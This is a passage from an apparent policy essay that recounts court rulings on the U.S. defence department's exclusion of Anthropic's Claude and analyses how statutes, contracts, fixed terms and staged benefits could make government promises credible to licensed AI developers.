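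The response went far beyond cancelling a contract. Over the following days, Trump and Hegseth labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products permanently, and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic argued that the ban could cost it billions of dollars in revenue, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* (2026). OpenAI made its own deal with the department within hours of the first measures.

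Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because the department had relied on two laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures in March and ruled against the government on 27 August. She found that officials had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising them and wanted to make "a public example" of it for its "arrogance", as the Associated Press reported in Fortune's *Judge* (2026). They had also given the company no proper chance to respond before acting.

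Lin did not require the department to buy anything. Her March order (Lin, 2026) left it free to move to other suppliers by lawful means, and MeriTalk reports that the August ruling did the same.

A federal appeals court in Washington reached a different result on 25 September. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Circuit, 2026), two of three judges upheld the department's decision to exclude Claude under a 2018 law on the security of government technology purchases. The law covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny or disrupt its use. The majority noted that restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and treated the company's good intentions as irrelevant.

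The majority also rejected the claim that the department had punished Anthropic for its opinions. It found that the department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for supporting more regulation of AI.

Both rulings can stand because the two laws define a supply chain risk differently. The Washington court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). For now, the department may keep Claude out of its own systems and the work contractors do for it, but Lin's ruling blocks the wider ban on doing business with Anthropic.

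The appeals could last for years. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The request was apparently still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the court would probably grant it. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive branch (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026)).

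### Doubts on both sides

This episode could reasonably alarm a developer considering a licence. Less than eight months after Anthropic signed its contract, the department treated the company's restrictions as a threat to national security. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in Washington, warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

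The department was also asking for fewer restrictions. An official who can make a developer add a safeguard might use the same power to make it remove one. A developer would therefore want the law to list the grounds on which officials could refuse or withdraw a licence. The public should want this too, since it would otherwise have to rely on every future official to use the power for safety.

The department had its own reasons to distrust Anthropic. Under Secretary Emil Michael pointed out that the company could alter Claude's safeguards and weights. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive military operation abroad, which made him doubt that the software would keep working when the department needed it. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding and said it had no remote "kill switch".

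The court did not find that reassuring, because Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the department could not keep using an old one forever. A licensing agency would have a similar problem, since a model that passes the agency's tests in March may behave differently after an update in June. The agency would need the power to retest the model and withdraw its licence if it failed.

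The two branches of government also want incompatible things from developers. Lieu and Moran's bill would require the kind of switch that the Defense Department feared Anthropic might have. A sensible law would specify who could use the switch, and might exempt military systems or let the armed forces control the switches on them.

Timing is another source of distrust. The 2018 law normally requires the government to notify a company and hear its response before excluding it, but lets officials act first in urgent cases. Hegseth made his formal decision on 3 March. The department notified Anthropic the next day, sent its supporting documents on 19 March and rejected the company's objections on 3 June. The court accepted this. A licensing agency would need a similar emergency procedure. But a developer could lose a great deal in three months, so it would want a short deadline, like the FRONTIER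 Act's 45-day limit on provisional orders.

### Making the promises hold

Suppose a licence costs a developer $300 million a year, and the government promises benefits worth $400 million a year for eight years. The developer expects a net gain of $800 million. But if it thinks there is an even chance that a new president will cancel the benefits after four years and keep the licensing requirement, its expected benefits fall by $800 million and the offer is worth nothing to it.

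The government needs to be able to cancel the benefits if the developer breaks the rules. If the licence is voluntary, a developer that leaves the scheme loses only $100 million for each remaining year, because it also avoids the cost of the licence. Releasing one model a month early would earn it $500 million, so the threat of losing the benefits would no longer deter it once fewer than five years remained.

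If the licence were compulsory, the developer would lose the full $400 million a year and still have to pay for the licence. The same threat would then work until the last 15 months. Inducements are therefore more effective once Congress has made licensing compulsory, although companies need them least then.

A government can write its promises in several ways, each of which handles these two problems differently.

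| Device | If the government changes its mind | If the developer breaks the rules | Where it works best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress has to pass another law | The agency withdraws the benefit on grounds set out in the law | Liability caps and preemption |
| Contract | The developer can sue for damages | The agency ends the contract and may reclaim money | Land, loans and grants |
| Fixed term | The promise lasts until a set date | The agency refuses to renew it | Indemnities and price guarantees |
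| Staged benefits | The developer loses only the later stages | The agency withholds the next stage | Power connections and loans |

A statute gives a developer better protection than an executive order. Trump cancelled President Biden's order on AI data centres on federal land after about six months. Congress would have to act to cancel a statutory benefit, but the benefit is less secure if Congress has to keep voting for it, as with the launch indemnity. Price-Anderson offers firmer protection because reactors already in the scheme stay covered after it expires.

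A contract lets the developer sue if the law changes. In the 1980s, federal regulators persuaded healthy savings institutions to take over failing ones by promising favourable accounting treatment. Congress restricted that treatment in 1989, and in *United States v. Winstar* (1996) the Supreme Court held that the government had to pay for breaking its promises. But the institutions won money years after the damage. A court judgment in 2034 would not give a developer the electricity it wanted in 2027. The contract might also allow the government to withdraw at little cost.

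With a fixed term, both sides know how long the promise should last. A term of more than four years will outlast at least one presidential election. The Atomic Energy Commission could guarantee the price of plutonium for up to seven years, which gave companies time to plan. But a developer has less to lose as the term runs out, so the agency should consider the developer's record and decide on renewal well before the end.

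Staged benefits limit how much either side can lose at once. A government could supply power to the first part of a data centre when the developer accepts the licence, and to the rest after the developer passes agreed tests and inspections. A developer that broke the rules would lose the remaining power, but it would already have part of what it wanted if the government broke its promise. Intelligence warnings are harder to stage because a government cannot take back information it has shared.

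Preemption is also awkward to withdraw, because overriding a state law normally helps every developer. Congress could instead override state laws only for developers with a valid federal licence. A developer that lost its licence would have to obey the stricter state rules again, without Congress changing anything for its competitors.

Congress could combine several of these devices in a liability cap. A statute could guarantee the cap for any accident that happened while the developer held a valid licence, even if a later Congress ended the scheme. The agency could withdraw the cap for future accidents if the developer broke the licence conditions, and the developer could ask a court for a quick review of that decision. The 2018 procurement law gives excluded suppliers 60 days to go to court. A licensing law would also need a deadline for the court's ruling, since Anthropic waited more than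 six months for one in Washington.
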